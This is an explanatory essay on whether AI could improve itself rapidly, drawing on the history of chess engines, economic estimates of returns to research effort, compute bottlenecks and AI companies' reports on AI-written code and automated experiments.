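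AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* treats the 1997 match as the point when chess programs became superhuman. By July 2021 the open-source engine Stockfish had a rating 665 points above Carlsen's record. Thompson and colleagues infer that the best human has about the same chance against Stockfish as a top amateur has against a grandmaster. The exact gap is uncertain because it is the difference between an engine rating and a human rating, but clearly no human can compete. Stockfish's developers have continued to improve it since 2021.

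### How fast learners, champions and engines improved

An individual can improve much faster than engines did. The psychologists Herbert Simon and William Chase estimated in 1973 that becoming a grandmaster takes about ten years of intense work. Fischer learned the moves at six and was a grandmaster at fifteen. A beginner has a rating of about 800 and a grandmaster needs 2,500, so someone who becomes a grandmaster in ten years gains about 170 points a year. However, every new player starts at about 800, while programmers can copy a finished engine in seconds and improve it from there.

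The best human rating has risen far more slowly, from Fischer's 2,785 to Carlsen's 2,882 in 42 years, or a little over two points a year. FIDE ratings may hide some of the improvement, because they don't have to change if every leading player gets better by the same amount. Top players have been able to train with superhuman engines since around 2000, for example, and any benefit they shared equally would not show up in their ratings.

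Engines took about 30 years to go from the level of an ordinary club player to beating the world champion. That is a gain of 40 to 45 rating points a year, depending on the rating given to Deep Blue. Estimates for longer periods are similar. Thompson and colleagues find an average of 37.6 points a year between 1957 and 2019, and Grace finds about 50 a year over the four decades before 2013.

Chess engines kept improving after they passed the human record. On one list that Grace examined, the leading engine gained about 50 points a year fairly smoothly from 1985 to 2007, a period that includes Deep Blue's victory. A later page by Grace, *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess*, counts at least 14 years of progress beyond the human range by 2020. So the best human level was no special barrier in chess, even though people had been refining their play for centuries. Progress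 also didn't speed up noticeably after engines passed that level, and there was little reason to expect it to, because playing superhuman chess doesn't help a program write a better chess program.

### Faster chips and better programs

A chess engine looks ahead through possible sequences of moves and estimates who is winning at the end of each. If each player always had ten moves to choose from, looking four moves ahead would mean examining 10,000 positions, and looking six ahead would mean examining a million. Computing power therefore has to grow exponentially for search depth to grow linearly.

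Searching deeper improves play, at least up to a point. Grace describes a 1970s experiment in which Ken Thompson, one of Belle's creators, played versions of Belle against each other that differed only in how far they searched. Each extra level added about 200 points between ratings of 1,400 and 2,000, but less above 2,000. Good programs can skip many bad moves, so searching one more level requires a computer only about six times as fast.

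The engineers planning Deep Blue likewise expected a tenfold increase in speed to add about 200 rating points. Thompson and colleagues later compared 31 programs from different years and found a gain of 242 points for each tenfold increase in computing power. Computing power statistically explained 88% of the differences in rating, leaving 12% for everything else, including better programming.

Some of the 88% attributed to computing power may have come from better ideas, because programs improved over the same decades in which computers got faster. Thompson and colleagues acknowledge that their figure includes the changes in algorithms needed to use the extra computing power. Separating the two causes requires changing either the computer or the program while keeping the other the same.

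Hippke (2020), in *Measuring hardware overhang*, simulated old computers by limiting how many positions Stockfish 8, a modern engine, could search. He ran 10,000 matches in which Stockfish played slower versions of itself and a series of older engines, and used old speed tests to work out which real computers matched each limit.

When limited to 68 million instructions per second, Stockfish 8 plays at Kasparov's level, a rating of about 2,850. An ordinary 1994 desktop computer with a 100 MHz Intel 486 chip could run about 70 million. A home computer running Stockfish's program could therefore have matched the world champion three years before Deep Blue did it with 480 special-purpose chess chips. In Hippke's *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)* (2021), the same engine reaches about 3,000 on a typical home computer from 1997. Hippke concludes that better algorithms improved play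 as much as 100 to 1,000 times more computing power would have, or about ten years of hardware progress.

He estimates that his computing figures are off by perhaps 20% and the dates by up to two years, neither of which would change the result much. A more important limitation is that he left the simulated computers with modern amounts of memory. Stockfish's developers also tested their ideas on modern computers, so programmers in 1994 might not have been able to develop a program of this quality, even though a 1994 computer could have run it.

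Some improvements in programming also help only on fast computers. The post *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?* therefore proposes measuring both how little computing power a new engine needs to beat an old one running on old hardware, and how much an old engine needs to beat a new one running on modern hardware. If the two results differed greatly, much of the progress in programming would have consisted of adapting to bigger machines.

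Hippke ran a version of the second match in *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware* (2021), comparing Stockfish 3, from 2013, with Stockfish 13, from 2021. The old version needed 32 times as much computing power to match the new one. A good home computer had become only about eight times as fast over those years, going from 10 million to 78 million positions a second. Giving Stockfish 3 that eightfold increase added 189 points to its rating, which closed 30% of the gap if the full gap is put at 631 points, or 50% if it is put at 379. He therefore attributes 30–50% of the recent progress to hardware and the other 50–70% to programming.

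Counting doublings gives a similar answer. An eightfold gain in hardware is three doublings and a 32-fold gain in software is five, so hardware supplied three of the eight doublings, or 38%. In 2013, Grace put hardware's share at roughly half, but warned that the estimates were very noisy. Hippke's experiments are better evidence for the split between hardware and software than the 88% figure, though they cover fewer programs and a shorter period.

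Rating lists alone can easily mislead about whether progress came from hardware or software. On the Swedish Chess Computer Association's list, nearly all the progress from 2007 to 2012 came in a single jump at the end of 2008. The association moved to faster computers then, but Grace found that it also added Deep Rybka 3, which produced a large jump on other lists whose hardware had stayed the same. The average engine gained about 120 points from the new computers, and the rest of the jump seems to have come from Rybka.

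Yudkowsky compares Deep Rybka 3 with Deep Blue to show how much programming can contribute to chess strength. Deep Rybka 3 was rated about 500 points higher, although its computer performed 2.4 billion arithmetic operations a second, compared with 11.8 billion for Deep Blue. Better programming surely helped, but these numbers are an unreliable measure of how much. The two ratings come from different scales, and general arithmetic is a poor measure for Deep Blue, whose special chips examined 200 million positions a second. Even Hippke's 2021 computer, running a much stronger engine, examined fewer than half as many.

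Yudkowsky also thought that algorithms had improved especially fast since programmers began to publish their engines' code. Robert Houdart, who wrote the leading engine Houdini, credited much of its strength to ideas from open-source programs. But Grace, writing in the same year as Yudkowsky, saw no general acceleration in the ratings, only one large jump in 2008 and little progress after it. Stockfish's later progress fits Yudkowsky's view better. Even the smaller estimate of 379 points in eight years comes to 47 points a year from programming alone. Nobody knows how fast the same people would have progressed without sharing their code, so this doesn't measure how much sharing helped.

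### Whether the gains were linear or exponential

In January 2018 Ed Felten, a computer scientist at Princeton, used the history of computer chess to argue against Good's case for an intelligence explosion. On the blog of the university's Center for Information Technology Policy, he showed that engine ratings had risen in a nearly straight line since the 1980s. Computing power and algorithms had both improved exponentially over the same period, so exponential growth in the inputs had produced only linear growth in chess skill.

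Felten then asked what would happen if designing machines were like playing chess. A machine with a much higher intelligence, *I*, would be only slightly better at designing its successor, because its performance as a designer would rise with the logarithm of *I*:

dI/dt = k log I

Intelligence would then grow only a little faster than linearly, so there would be no explosion. Based on his study of computational complexity, Felten finds it very plausible that machine design works this way, though he doesn't claim to know that it does. He thinks people who predict an explosion have to show why the returns would be better.

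Ord replies to such claims that the line is straight because of the choice of scale. Elo is the logarithm of a more basic measure of playing strength, in which the ratio of two players' strengths gives the odds between them. A player twice as strong as another wins two points for every one it loses. On this measure, a gain of 50 Elo points a year is growth of 33% a year, so one could equally well say that chess engines have improved exponentially.

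Felten had already answered a version of this objection in CITP's *Singularity Skepticism 3* (2018). He agreed that the exponential scale gives the same predictions as Elo, but he considered Elo the natural scale because chess officials had chosen it long before anyone used it to argue about AI. The US Chess Federation also divides players into classes 200 Elo points wide. A commenter replied that players can really only be ranked from weakest to strongest, so any numbers attached to them are arbitrary. Felten conceded that this was "arguably correct for chess".

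Ord is right about the word "linear", and a graph of Elo can't by itself show that machines improve slowly. But changing the scale from Elo to odds gives only limited support to the idea of an explosion. If a tenfold increase in computing power adds 242 points, it multiplies the odds by about four, so even on the exponential scale the output grows more slowly than the input. A steady 50 points a year doubles the odds every 2.4 years, with no sign that the doubling time is getting shorter. Ord also points out that switching between a quantity and its logarithm can't create or remove a singularity, because if one goes to infinity on some date, so does the other.

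Grace suggests that anyone predicting whether self-improvement will accelerate should probably measure progress in the same units as the inputs. Hippke's second experiment does this for chess. Eight years of programming improvements helped Stockfish as much as 32 times the computing power would have, so its efficiency doubled about every 1.6 years. This algorithmic efficiency, the quantity *A* in the Jones-type models, grew exponentially while Elo ratings rose roughly linearly.

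The linear Elo record is therefore no evidence that algorithmic efficiency improves linearly. Felten could still be right that greater efficiency brings disappointing results. But to apply this to AI research, he would need to know how much more research a laboratory gets done when its AI becomes ten times as efficient. A chess program gains 242 Elo points from ten times the computing power, but the benefit to research may be much larger or much smaller.

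Felten's equation also assumes that a machine's performance as a designer determines how many units of intelligence it adds each year, rather than its percentage growth. The chess record can't test this assumption. Suppose a machine's intelligence rises from 10 to 10,000, so its performance as a designer, which follows the logarithm, rises from 1 to 4. In Felten's equation, it now adds four times as many units a year, but because it already has a thousand times as many, its percentage growth has almost stopped. Engineers often improve technology by a percentage, however, as chip designers did for decades. If designing four times as well quadrupled the percentage growth rate, the equation would be dI/dt = kI log I, the formula Kurzweil preferred, and growth would be faster than exponential unless ideas got harder to find. Logarithmic returns alone therefore don't rule out an intelligence explosion.

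Yudkowsky had discussed the same pattern five years before Felten. He described a position he called the "intelligence fizzle", in which exponentially greater investment brings only linear gains in performance and self-improvement soon peters out. He listed chess as possible evidence for it, since a fixed program needs exponentially more computing power for each linear gain in depth and rating. But he also listed cases with different patterns, such as the growth of human ancestors' brains and the improvement of computer chips. In his view, these cases follow no single law of returns, and picking a favourite example proves nothing.

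He suggested modeling what causes improvement in each case. For chess, the model would include computing power and the total time that human engineers had spent on the programs. One could then ask what would happen if the engineers themselves became faster or more intelligent. This is a better use of the record than extending the line on Felten's graph, but there is hardly any reliable data on programmers' time. Grace points out that even when one person writes an engine, nobody knows how many hours it took or how many of its ideas came from other people.

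### The limit of perfect play

Chess skill has a maximum on any scale. Every position has at least one move that leads to the best available result, and a player who always finds such a move can't improve. Felten uses this to estimate how far engines are from perfect play. Suppose an engine chooses a wrong move 1% of the time and each side makes 50 moves in a game. The engine errs about once every two games, so it plays perfectly in about half of them. Even if it loses all the others, it will score at least 25% against a perfect player, so it is at most about 200 points behind.

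Felten cites research by Ken Regan, who studied the errors of strong engines and estimated that perfect play would earn a rating of around 3,600. Stockfish was then at about 3,400, so Felten expected progress to level off within a few years. Stockfish was rated 3,547 in 2021, but we can't tell from this whether he was right, especially since the ratings may come from different lists. Grace wrote in 2020 that she knew of no particular upper bound on ratings. A bound must exist, because chess is a finite game, but its value is uncertain.

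One of Felten's readers, an International Master in correspondence chess, proposed a more direct measurement. Computers have worked out the correct result for every position with seven or fewer pieces. One could switch off an engine's access to these answers, give it many such positions and count its mistakes. This would measure how far the engine is from perfect play in simple endings, though the result might not hold for a full board.

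If chess ratings stop rising, it may be because little about the game remains to be mastered, so a plateau wouldn't show that machine intelligence in general had stopped improving. In Go, perfect play seems to be further above human play than it is in chess. Thompson and colleagues give the program AlphaGo Zero a rating of 5,135, more than 1,300 points above the human champion's 3,800.

### AlphaZero's self-play

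AlphaZero, which Google DeepMind announced in December 2017, is the closest thing in chess to a closed feedback loop. It started with the rules and an untrained neural network, and used no human games in training. The program played against itself, using the network to guide its search for moves. It then adjusted the network to better predict the moves the search had selected and the eventual winner. The improved network made the search stronger, which produced better games for the next round of training.

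DeepMind reported that AlphaZero overtook Stockfish after about four hours of training. Comparing this with a grandmaster's ten years is a little unfair, because DeepMind used 5,000 of Google's specialised AI chips to generate the games. The four hours therefore amount to about 20,000 chip-hours. AlphaZero learned quickly because it could play thousands of games at once, but it needed far more practice than a human does. It played 44 million games in the full nine hours of training, and a person playing ten games a day would need about 12,000 years to play as many.

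AlphaZero's rating rose steeply at first and then flattened. It passed Stockfish after about 300,000 of its 700,000 training steps. In a 100-game match against Stockfish at the end of training, it won 28 games, drew 72 and lost none. That score of 64% corresponds to a lead of about 100 rating points, so the last 400,000 or so steps added only about 100 points. Felten and Grace both put its final rating at around 3,500.

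Some of Felten's readers considered the match unfair. One objected that Stockfish had to play without its tables of openings and endings, and had to spend exactly a minute on each move when it would normally save time for difficult positions. He concluded that AlphaZero's true rating was only about 2,780, which Felten doubted. DeepMind later published a 1,000-game match with more normal time limits. AlphaZero won 155 games, lost 6 and drew the rest, which put it about 50 rating points ahead. AlphaZero therefore seems to have been the stronger player, but by less than the first match suggested.

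AlphaZero shows that a feedback loop can take a system from random play to better than any human in hours, without human examples, and that its progress can level off soon afterwards. The limit of perfect play, the fixed size of the network or the training schedule might have caused the flattening, but we can't tell which from this one run. AlphaZero fits Ord's expectation that loops that take only seconds will level off quickly when the rest of the system stays the same.

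The loop improved only the network's judgement of chess positions, however. DeepMind's researchers designed the network, the search and the training method, and AlphaZero could not change those designs. After millions of games it was much better at playing chess but no better at inventing ways to learn chess, which is the ability Good's argument requires.

Since 2020 Stockfish has also used a small neural network, which its developers train on positions that engines have scored. Engines therefore help produce the next engine, but people still choose the training data, write the code and decide which changes to keep.

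### Differences between chess and AI research

AlphaZero's loop was unusually easy to build because the rules of chess are fixed. A program can simulate a complete game perfectly, so it can produce as much practice as its computers allow. AI researchers have no such simulator for their own work. They can have an AI propose a thousand new training methods in an afternoon, but they have to train models to find out which methods work, and training takes computing power and time. The goals of AI research also change as people want AI to do new things, while the goal of a chess engine was the same in 2021 as it was for Mac Hack in 1967.

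Chess also gives a clear result as soon as the game ends. A programmer can change one line of an engine, play the new version against the old one and keep whichever wins more. Detecting a small improvement takes many games. Yudkowsky reports that Deep Rybka 3's rating had a margin of error of about 23 points after 1,251 games. The margin shrinks with the square root of the number of games, so reducing it to 2.3 points would take about 125,000 games. Programmers can run that many short games on a set of ordinary computers. An AI laboratory can't repeat a three-month training run 125,000 times, so it has to test most ideas on much smaller models and hope that the results carry over.

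## Estimates from past research effort

Chess programmers left thousands of ratings but hardly any record of their working hours. Other fields have decades of data on research spending, staff or published papers. Economists use these data to estimate the returns to research effort, r, by dividing the growth rate of efficiency by the growth rate of the effort behind it. People did nearly all of this research, so using these estimates to predict what AI researchers would achieve assumes that research by AI would have similar returns.

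### Moore's law and the cost of steady progress

The best-known study of this kind is *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), by the economists Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones and colleagues. One of their cases is Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. They found that keeping up this pace took about 18 times as many researchers in 2014 as in the early 1970s.

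An 18-fold increase in research effort is a little over four doublings. The number of transistors doubled about 21 times over the same period, so r was about 5, which is high enough to favor a self-improving cycle despite the rising effort. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson give similar values in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). They estimate r at about 7 for computing hardware in general and about 5 for graphics processors from 2006 to 2022, but warn that both may be somewhat too high.

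Ideas for better chips got harder to find, but not nearly fast enough to push r below 1. Progress still didn't accelerate, because the chips weren't doing the research, and doubling their speed did not double the number of engineers.

An r of 5 is still too high for a loop in which only research labour grows, because Bloom and colleagues measured effort by spending, which buys equipment as well as labour. Chan and colleagues point out that r is lower if labour increases and everything else stays fixed.

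### Measured returns in software

Most of the software estimates come from Epoch AI, a research organisation that collects data on AI progress. The table shows the values that Forethought reports.

| Field | Central estimate of r |
|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.8 |
| Linear programming | 1.1 |
| Computer vision | 1.4 |
| Reinforcement learning (efficiency in using data) | 1.6 |
| Solvers for logic problems | 3.5 |
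| Algorithms in general | about 4 |

Epoch compared efficiency in computer vision, which doubled about every nine months between 2012 and 2022, with the number of researchers in the field. The resulting 90% range is 0.8 to 2.4, which is consistent with both a loop that fades and one that accelerates strongly.

The value of 4 for algorithms in general is Forethought's own estimate and is much rougher. The median type of algorithm became 28% more efficient each year on large problems, while American programming jobs and computer science degrees grew by about 7% a year. But most programmers don't invent algorithms, so their number may be a poor measure of research effort.

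Forethought also adjusts for progress that these figures leave out. Companies improve a model after its main training, and new methods let AI do things that it couldn't do before at any price. Forethought thinks each of these might multiply r by as much as 2, and its best guess is that r for AI software is between 1 and 4. The adjustments are judgements, and the upper half of that range depends heavily on them.

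Ho and Whitfill (2025), in Epoch's *The Software Intelligence Explosion Debate Needs Experiments*, estimated r for computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models. They measured effort by the number of papers published in each field. Their central estimates range from 1.2 to 1.9, and the highest is for language models. The 90% range for language models, 1.07 to 3.21, lies entirely above the threshold. The other two ranges, 0.73 to 2.09 and 0.38 to 2.71, extend well below it.

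Ho and Whitfill acknowledge weaknesses in this method. Language models use residual connections, which let information skip layers of a neural network, an idea that owes a lot to computer vision. Counting only language papers leaves out the work behind that idea, but adding every computer vision paper would include a lot of irrelevant research. Ho and Whitfill also had only an average growth rate for efficiency, so they had to assume that progress was constant.

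They therefore tried a second method, using OpenAI's inputs from 2022 to 2025. Spending on computing power grew about 3.7-fold a year and staff about 2.3-fold. Computing power took roughly two thirds of the research budget, so by a weighted average, total effort grew about 3.2-fold a year. Efficiency grew about threefold a year. These figures give an r of about 0.95, compared with 1.9 from the paper count for language models. This method also leaves out academic research, which OpenAI draws on. Academic effort has probably grown more slowly, so including it would raise r.

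### Tenfold acceleration in a year and a half

An r above 1 means that fully automated research speeds up, but it doesn't determine how quickly. Chan and colleagues estimate that the pace of AI progress would rise tenfold within about 1.5 years of full automation if r stayed at the levels Ho and Whitfill found and no other bottleneck appeared. A year of progress at today's pace would then take about five weeks.

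Their calculation averages the central values for the three fields, which gives a λ of 1.40 and a β of 1.01. The difference is 0.39, so each doubling of efficiency multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.39, or 1.31, and the next doubling takes 76% as long. A tenfold rise in the growth rate needs about 8.5 doublings of efficiency. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, as a recent estimate of software progress suggests, all 8.5 take about 17 months.

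The same model has a general formula. If efficiency starts out growing at a rate g, the time until it grows ten times as fast is:

t = 0.9 / ((λ − β) g)

If efficiency starts by tripling every year (g = ln 3, or 1.10) and λ − β is 0.5, the tenfold rise takes about 1.6 years. Chan and colleagues' inputs, which correspond to a starting gain of about fivefold a year, give 1.4 years. The table shows how the time changes as both inputs vary.

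| Efficiency gain per year at the start | λ − β | Years until progress is ten times as fast | Total efficiency gain by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10-fold | 0.39 | 1.0 | 370-fold |
| 5-fold | 0.39 | 1.4 | 370-fold |
| 3-fold | 0.50 | 1.6 | 100-fold |
| 3-fold | 0.39 | 2.1 | 370-fold |
| 5-fold | 0.17 | 3.3 | 760,000-fold |
| 1.5-fold | 0.39 | 5.7 | 370-fold |
| 3-fold | 0.10 | 8.2 | 10 billion-fold |

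The starting gains come from published estimates. Cunningham and colleagues list estimates ranging from 1.5-fold a year, for the main training of small models, to tenfold a year, for all AI software together. The choice of estimate alone can change the answer from one year to almost six.

The value of λ − β is even less certain. A λ of 1.40 means that doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times as fast, whereas duplicated effort should keep λ at 1 or below. If λ is 0.6 and r stays at 1.4, λ − β falls to 0.17 and the tenfold rise takes more than twice as long. Historical data can't easily rule this out, because when effort and efficiency both grow at steady rates, the data determine only the ratio of λ to β. An estimate of r can therefore be right about whether progress accelerates even if the date predicted from it is badly wrong. If r is below 1, as it is in much of the range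 for two of the three fields, the tenfold rise never happens.

The model also breaks down soon after the pace has risen tenfold. With Chan and colleagues' inputs, efficiency reaches infinity about two months later. Something must slow the process before then, but we can't tell from the model whether the slowdown would come before or after the tenfold mark.

Progress could still be fast if r is below 1. Forethought considers a case where AI automates all the research and immediately cuts the doubling time for efficiency to one month, but r is only 0.7. Each doubling then takes 35% longer than the last, yet efficiency still rises about 30-fold in the first year.

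### The threshold of 15% per point

Cunningham and colleagues ask whether AI already improves itself strongly enough for progress to keep accelerating. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one score. They put the threshold for continued acceleration at a 15% gain in research productivity per point, and roughly estimate the actual gain at 9%.

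The 15% comes from multiplying three quantities, whose product has to be above 1:

- The returns to research effort, r, which they put at about 1. Efficiency has roughly tripled each year, and so have staff and the computing power for experiments.
- The rise in capability when efficiency improves. Doubling the computing power used in training has raised the index by about 4.5 points, and they assume that doubling algorithmic efficiency does the same.
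- The rise in research effort when capability improves, which is the unknown.

If r is 1, each doubling of efficiency has to double research effort. Each doubling of efficiency brings 4.5 points, so each point has to increase research effort by roughly 15%, compounded.

The estimate of the actual figure starts with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when studies did not clearly show that AI made engineers faster. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher, and Anthropic's staff have reported a fourfold uplift from using Claude. Spread evenly over the 16 points, that is a gain of 9% per point, or about 60% of what the model requires.

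Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely an overestimate. If the true uplift were twofold, the result would be only 4% a point. Even a correct figure for the uplift in people's work would overstate the gain in research as a whole, because labour is only one input.

Other assumptions could reverse the conclusion. If AI software as a whole becomes ten times as efficient each year while research inputs triple, r is about 2.1 and the threshold falls to about 7%, below 9%. But companies have recently devoted far more computing power to running AI programmers, and counting this extra research effort would lower r and raise the threshold.

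The 9% is also an average over a period in which AI became much more useful. Suppose the first 12 points doubled research output and the last four doubled it again. The average would still be 9%, but the last four points would each have added 19%, well above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think the figure is probably rising, and they don't rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

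This sounds more cautious than Chan and colleagues' tenfold speed-up, mostly because Cunningham's group considers present-day AI, which still works alongside people, while Chan's group considers full automation. Chan's group also assumes that doubling efficiency doubles the research workforce. Under that assumption, the last two quantities in Cunningham's condition multiply to 1, so the condition depends only on whether r is above 1.

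Chan and colleagues use values of r from 1.2 to 1.9, based on counts of papers. Cunningham and colleagues include the rapid growth in computing power for experiments and get about 1. If computing power accounts for much of past progress, adding AI researchers without adding chips will achieve less than the higher values suggest.

### Experiments and the supply of computing power

Testing new training methods takes a lot of computing power. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that about 90% of OpenAI's research computing power in 2024 went to experiments and other training that didn't directly produce a released model. If AI multiplies the number of researchers but not the number of chips, the researchers may have to wait for results.

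In an example from Ho and Whitfill, computing power accounts for two thirds of research effort, and a 1% increase in labour alone always raises that effort by a third of 1%. With fixed hardware, the value of r that matters for the loop is then a third of the measured value, so central estimates of 1.2 to 1.9 fall to 0.4 to 0.6, all below the threshold.

That calculation assumes that labour can replace computing power to a particular degree. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure that degree. The elasticity of substitution, σ, is the percentage by which a company raises its ratio of computing power to labour when wages rise by 1% relative to the price of computing. If σ is above 1, AI labour can replace scarce computing power well enough for the usual threshold to apply. If σ is below 1, extra labour eventually achieves almost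 nothing, and progress could accelerate indefinitely only if discoveries made further discoveries so much easier that a fixed group of human researchers would also keep speeding up. Whitfill and Wu find that fairly implausible.

They collected 27 yearly observations from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese company DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, and analysed them in two ways.

| What counts as the computing input | Estimated σ | Meaning |
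|---|---|---|
| Total research computing power | 2.58 | Labour readily replaces it |
| Number of experiments near the size of the largest models | −0.10 | Labour can't replace it |

The model does not allow a negative σ, but the estimate of −0.10 is statistically indistinguishable from zero. At σ = 0, extra labour is useless without extra experiments.

The two answers come from the same data. Computing became much cheaper relative to wages, and companies bought so much more of it that wages fell as a share of spending, as one would expect if computing power replaces labour. But the largest models grew so fast that an experiment near their size became more expensive relative to wages. Companies spent a growing share of their budgets on these experiments even as the price rose, so they probably can't do without them.

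The result for large experiments is weaker than it looks because Whitfill and Wu had no yearly data on research computing power. They assumed that every company always used one third as much for research as for training, so the number of experiments a company could run at the size of its largest models is the same in every year of their data, even if the real number changed. They acknowledge that this estimate could be badly wrong. The one-third ratio came from a news report about OpenAI in 2024, and it is hard to reconcile with the estimate that 90% of OpenAI's research computing power went to experiments, though the two may define research differently.

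The more optimistic result is shaky too. Whitfill and Wu describe their findings as similar in every check they ran, but when they adjusted how they calculated computing prices, σ for total computing power fell from 2.58 to 0.89, which is on the other side of the threshold. With data from only four companies, these estimates are too fragile to settle the question.

Even if σ is below 1 and a bottleneck rules out endless acceleration, years of progress could still happen in months. Davidson's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) examines a formula that economists use for such cases. With a σ of about 0.83, an unlimited supply of superintelligent AI researchers would make software progress about 30 times as fast. This limit is very sensitive to σ. If labour and computing power start with equal weight, it is twofold at a σ of 0.5 and about a thousandfold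 at 0.91.

### Ways around a shortage of experiments

The most direct reply is that better software reduces the computing power each experiment needs. Forethought gives the example of an algorithm so efficient that a researcher could train a model the size of GPT-3, OpenAI's leading language model in 2020, on a laptop. If every doubling of efficiency doubles both the number of AI researchers and the number of useful experiments they can run, the two inputs grow at the same rate, and the usual threshold for r applies no matter how poorly one substitutes for the other.

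But greater efficiency lets a laboratory run more useful experiments only if experiments at earlier scales remain useful. When efficiency doubles, a laboratory can train a GPT-3-sized model for half the cost, but it will probably use the saving to make its best model more capable. An experiment at the scale of its best model then takes as many chips as before, so the laboratory can't run more of them. Whitfill and Wu assume this in their version with large experiments.

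Researchers can often avoid full-sized experiments by extrapolating from small ones. OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 using models trained with less than a thousandth of the computing power. But a fixed ability to extrapolate gives only a one-time gain. In Whitfill and Wu's model, predicting from experiments a thousandth of the size makes a thousand times as many possible but doesn't change the conditions for an explosion. To escape the bottleneck, AI researchers would have to keep getting better at learning from smaller experiments.

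Forethought thinks AI researchers might make up for limited computing power by using it better. They could check every experiment for bugs in advance, stop it as soon as the answer was clear, and compare the result with everything else the laboratory had found. They could also concentrate on work that needs little computing power, such as writing better instructions and tools for an existing model. These suggestions seem reasonable, but there are no historical data on how much they would help. Forethought still lowers its best guess for r from 1–4 to 0.5–2 when hardware is fixed.

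### Algorithms that help only at large scale

Some of the measured progress in algorithms may also have depended on growth in computing power. According to Cunningham and colleagues, Hans Gundlach and colleagues (2025) found that algorithmic progress in the main stage of training was about 2.5-fold a year for the largest models but only 1.5-fold for small ones. Over five years, those rates compound to gains of about 98-fold and eightfold. One reason for the gap is that the transformer, the design behind modern language models, brings large gains only when computing power is plentiful.

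Researchers usually measure algorithmic efficiency by taking the total improvement in AI and subtracting what computing power alone would have achieved. If an algorithm helps only because computers have grown, this method still counts the gain as algorithmic progress. The measured r is then too high for a world in which computing power stays constant. The 15% calculation has a related problem, since it assumes that better algorithms raise capability as much as extra chips do.

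Forethought adds that each increase in computing power may have made new easy discoveries possible, because nobody had tried to design algorithms for models of that size before. A laboratory with fixed hardware would use up the easy discoveries at its scale and get no new ones.

Cunningham and colleagues agree that the usual measure is wrong, but they explain the pattern differently. Companies expected to have more chips every year, so they had good reason to look for algorithms that worked well on more chips and little reason to look for ones that made the best use of a fixed number. Academic researchers with small budgets already do some of that second kind of work. AI told to improve itself on fixed hardware might find gains that companies have neglected. This explanation is plausible, but it would mean that the historical r describes a different search from the one automated researchers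 would carry out.

### Automated research outside the historical range

The Jones model was designed for economies in which the number of researchers grows by a few per cent a year, but full automation would be a far larger change. Leading AI companies employ thousands of researchers. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI alone could run the equivalent of 2 million to 200 million, if expert-level AI cost no more to run than present systems. They divide the amount of text that OpenAI's computers could generate in a day by the amount an AI produces on a task that takes a human researcher one day.

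Taken literally, a λ of 1.40 would imply that a thousandfold increase in researchers immediately makes progress 16,000 times as fast. Chan and colleagues avoid this by starting their calculation at the present pace, and they warn that the model may not apply to such large numbers of researchers. Some experiments have to follow others, which limits parallel work, as Trammell argues. Past data come from workforces too small to show where those limits are.

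Historical estimates also measure the effect of having more researchers, not more intelligent ones. Ho and Whitfill point out that r could be well above the measured values if greater intelligence helps research more than greater numbers do. But progress in raising intelligence has plausibly been slower than progress in efficiency, so r would be lower if the goal is to raise intelligence.

Most estimates of r for AI use the efficiency of *training* a model, but the number of AI researchers a company can run depends on the efficiency of *using* one. The two may have different returns. Researchers also don't know how much past progress came from better data rather than better algorithms. If most of it came from data, AI that was excellent at designing algorithms might have less effect than the historical r implies.

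Ho and Whitfill want laboratories to give research teams randomly chosen amounts of computing power and compare how many improvements each team finds. As a cheaper first step, Cunningham and colleagues suggest asking research managers how much faster they would progress with twice the staff, twice the computing power, or both. They also want companies to publish how much of their research budget they spend on running AI models, since they found no public data on this.

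## What AI companies report about AI building AI

AI companies hold much of the data that the historical estimates lack, but they publish only some of it. According to *When AI Builds AI*, by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, the public evidence on automated AI research depends almost entirely on "patchy, voluntary releases" by the companies. Anthropic and OpenAI made the most detailed of these releases between June and September 2026.

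### Code at Anthropic

Claude, Anthropic's AI model, wrote more than 80% of the code merged into the company's shared codebase in May 2026, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026). The share had been in the low single digits before February 2025, when Anthropic released Claude Code, a tool that lets Claude write and run programs itself. The paper also reports that the typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. The amount per engineer had stayed constant between 2021 and 2024.

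Anthropic counted lines of code and attributed some of them to Claude. People typed less than 20% of the lines, because the unattributed ones include some that Claude wrote and some that other software generated automatically. Anthropic's leaders have put Claude's share at 90% or more, but they also counted scripts and experimental code.

Anthropic says the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because it measures the quantity of code, not its quality. Many of its staff think Claude's code was worse than human-written code in late 2025 and about as good by mid-2026, though some disagree.

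Claude has also needed less correction. On the most open-ended problems, where the engineer isn't sure what the answer looks like, it succeeded in 76% of sessions in May 2026, up from about 26% six months earlier. In one such session, Claude investigated why a routine upgrade had begun to crash tens of thousands of training jobs. It found the setting responsible in about two hours, and Anthropic estimates that this would normally have taken two to three days. However, another copy of Claude judged which sessions succeeded, and the mix of problems that engineers hand over changes from month to month.

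### Running experiments and choosing them

Anthropic gives every new model the same test. The model receives code that trains a small AI system and has to make the code run as fast as possible without failing any correctness checks. Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast.

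Anthropic warns that the multiples depend on how much room for improvement the starting code leaves, so the result does not imply that real training runs would become 52 times as fast. The comparison between models is sounder because they all started from the same code. The comparison with people covers at most one working day, and a person given a month might get much further. The test also gives the model a fixed goal and an exact score, whereas researchers spend much of their time deciding what to try.

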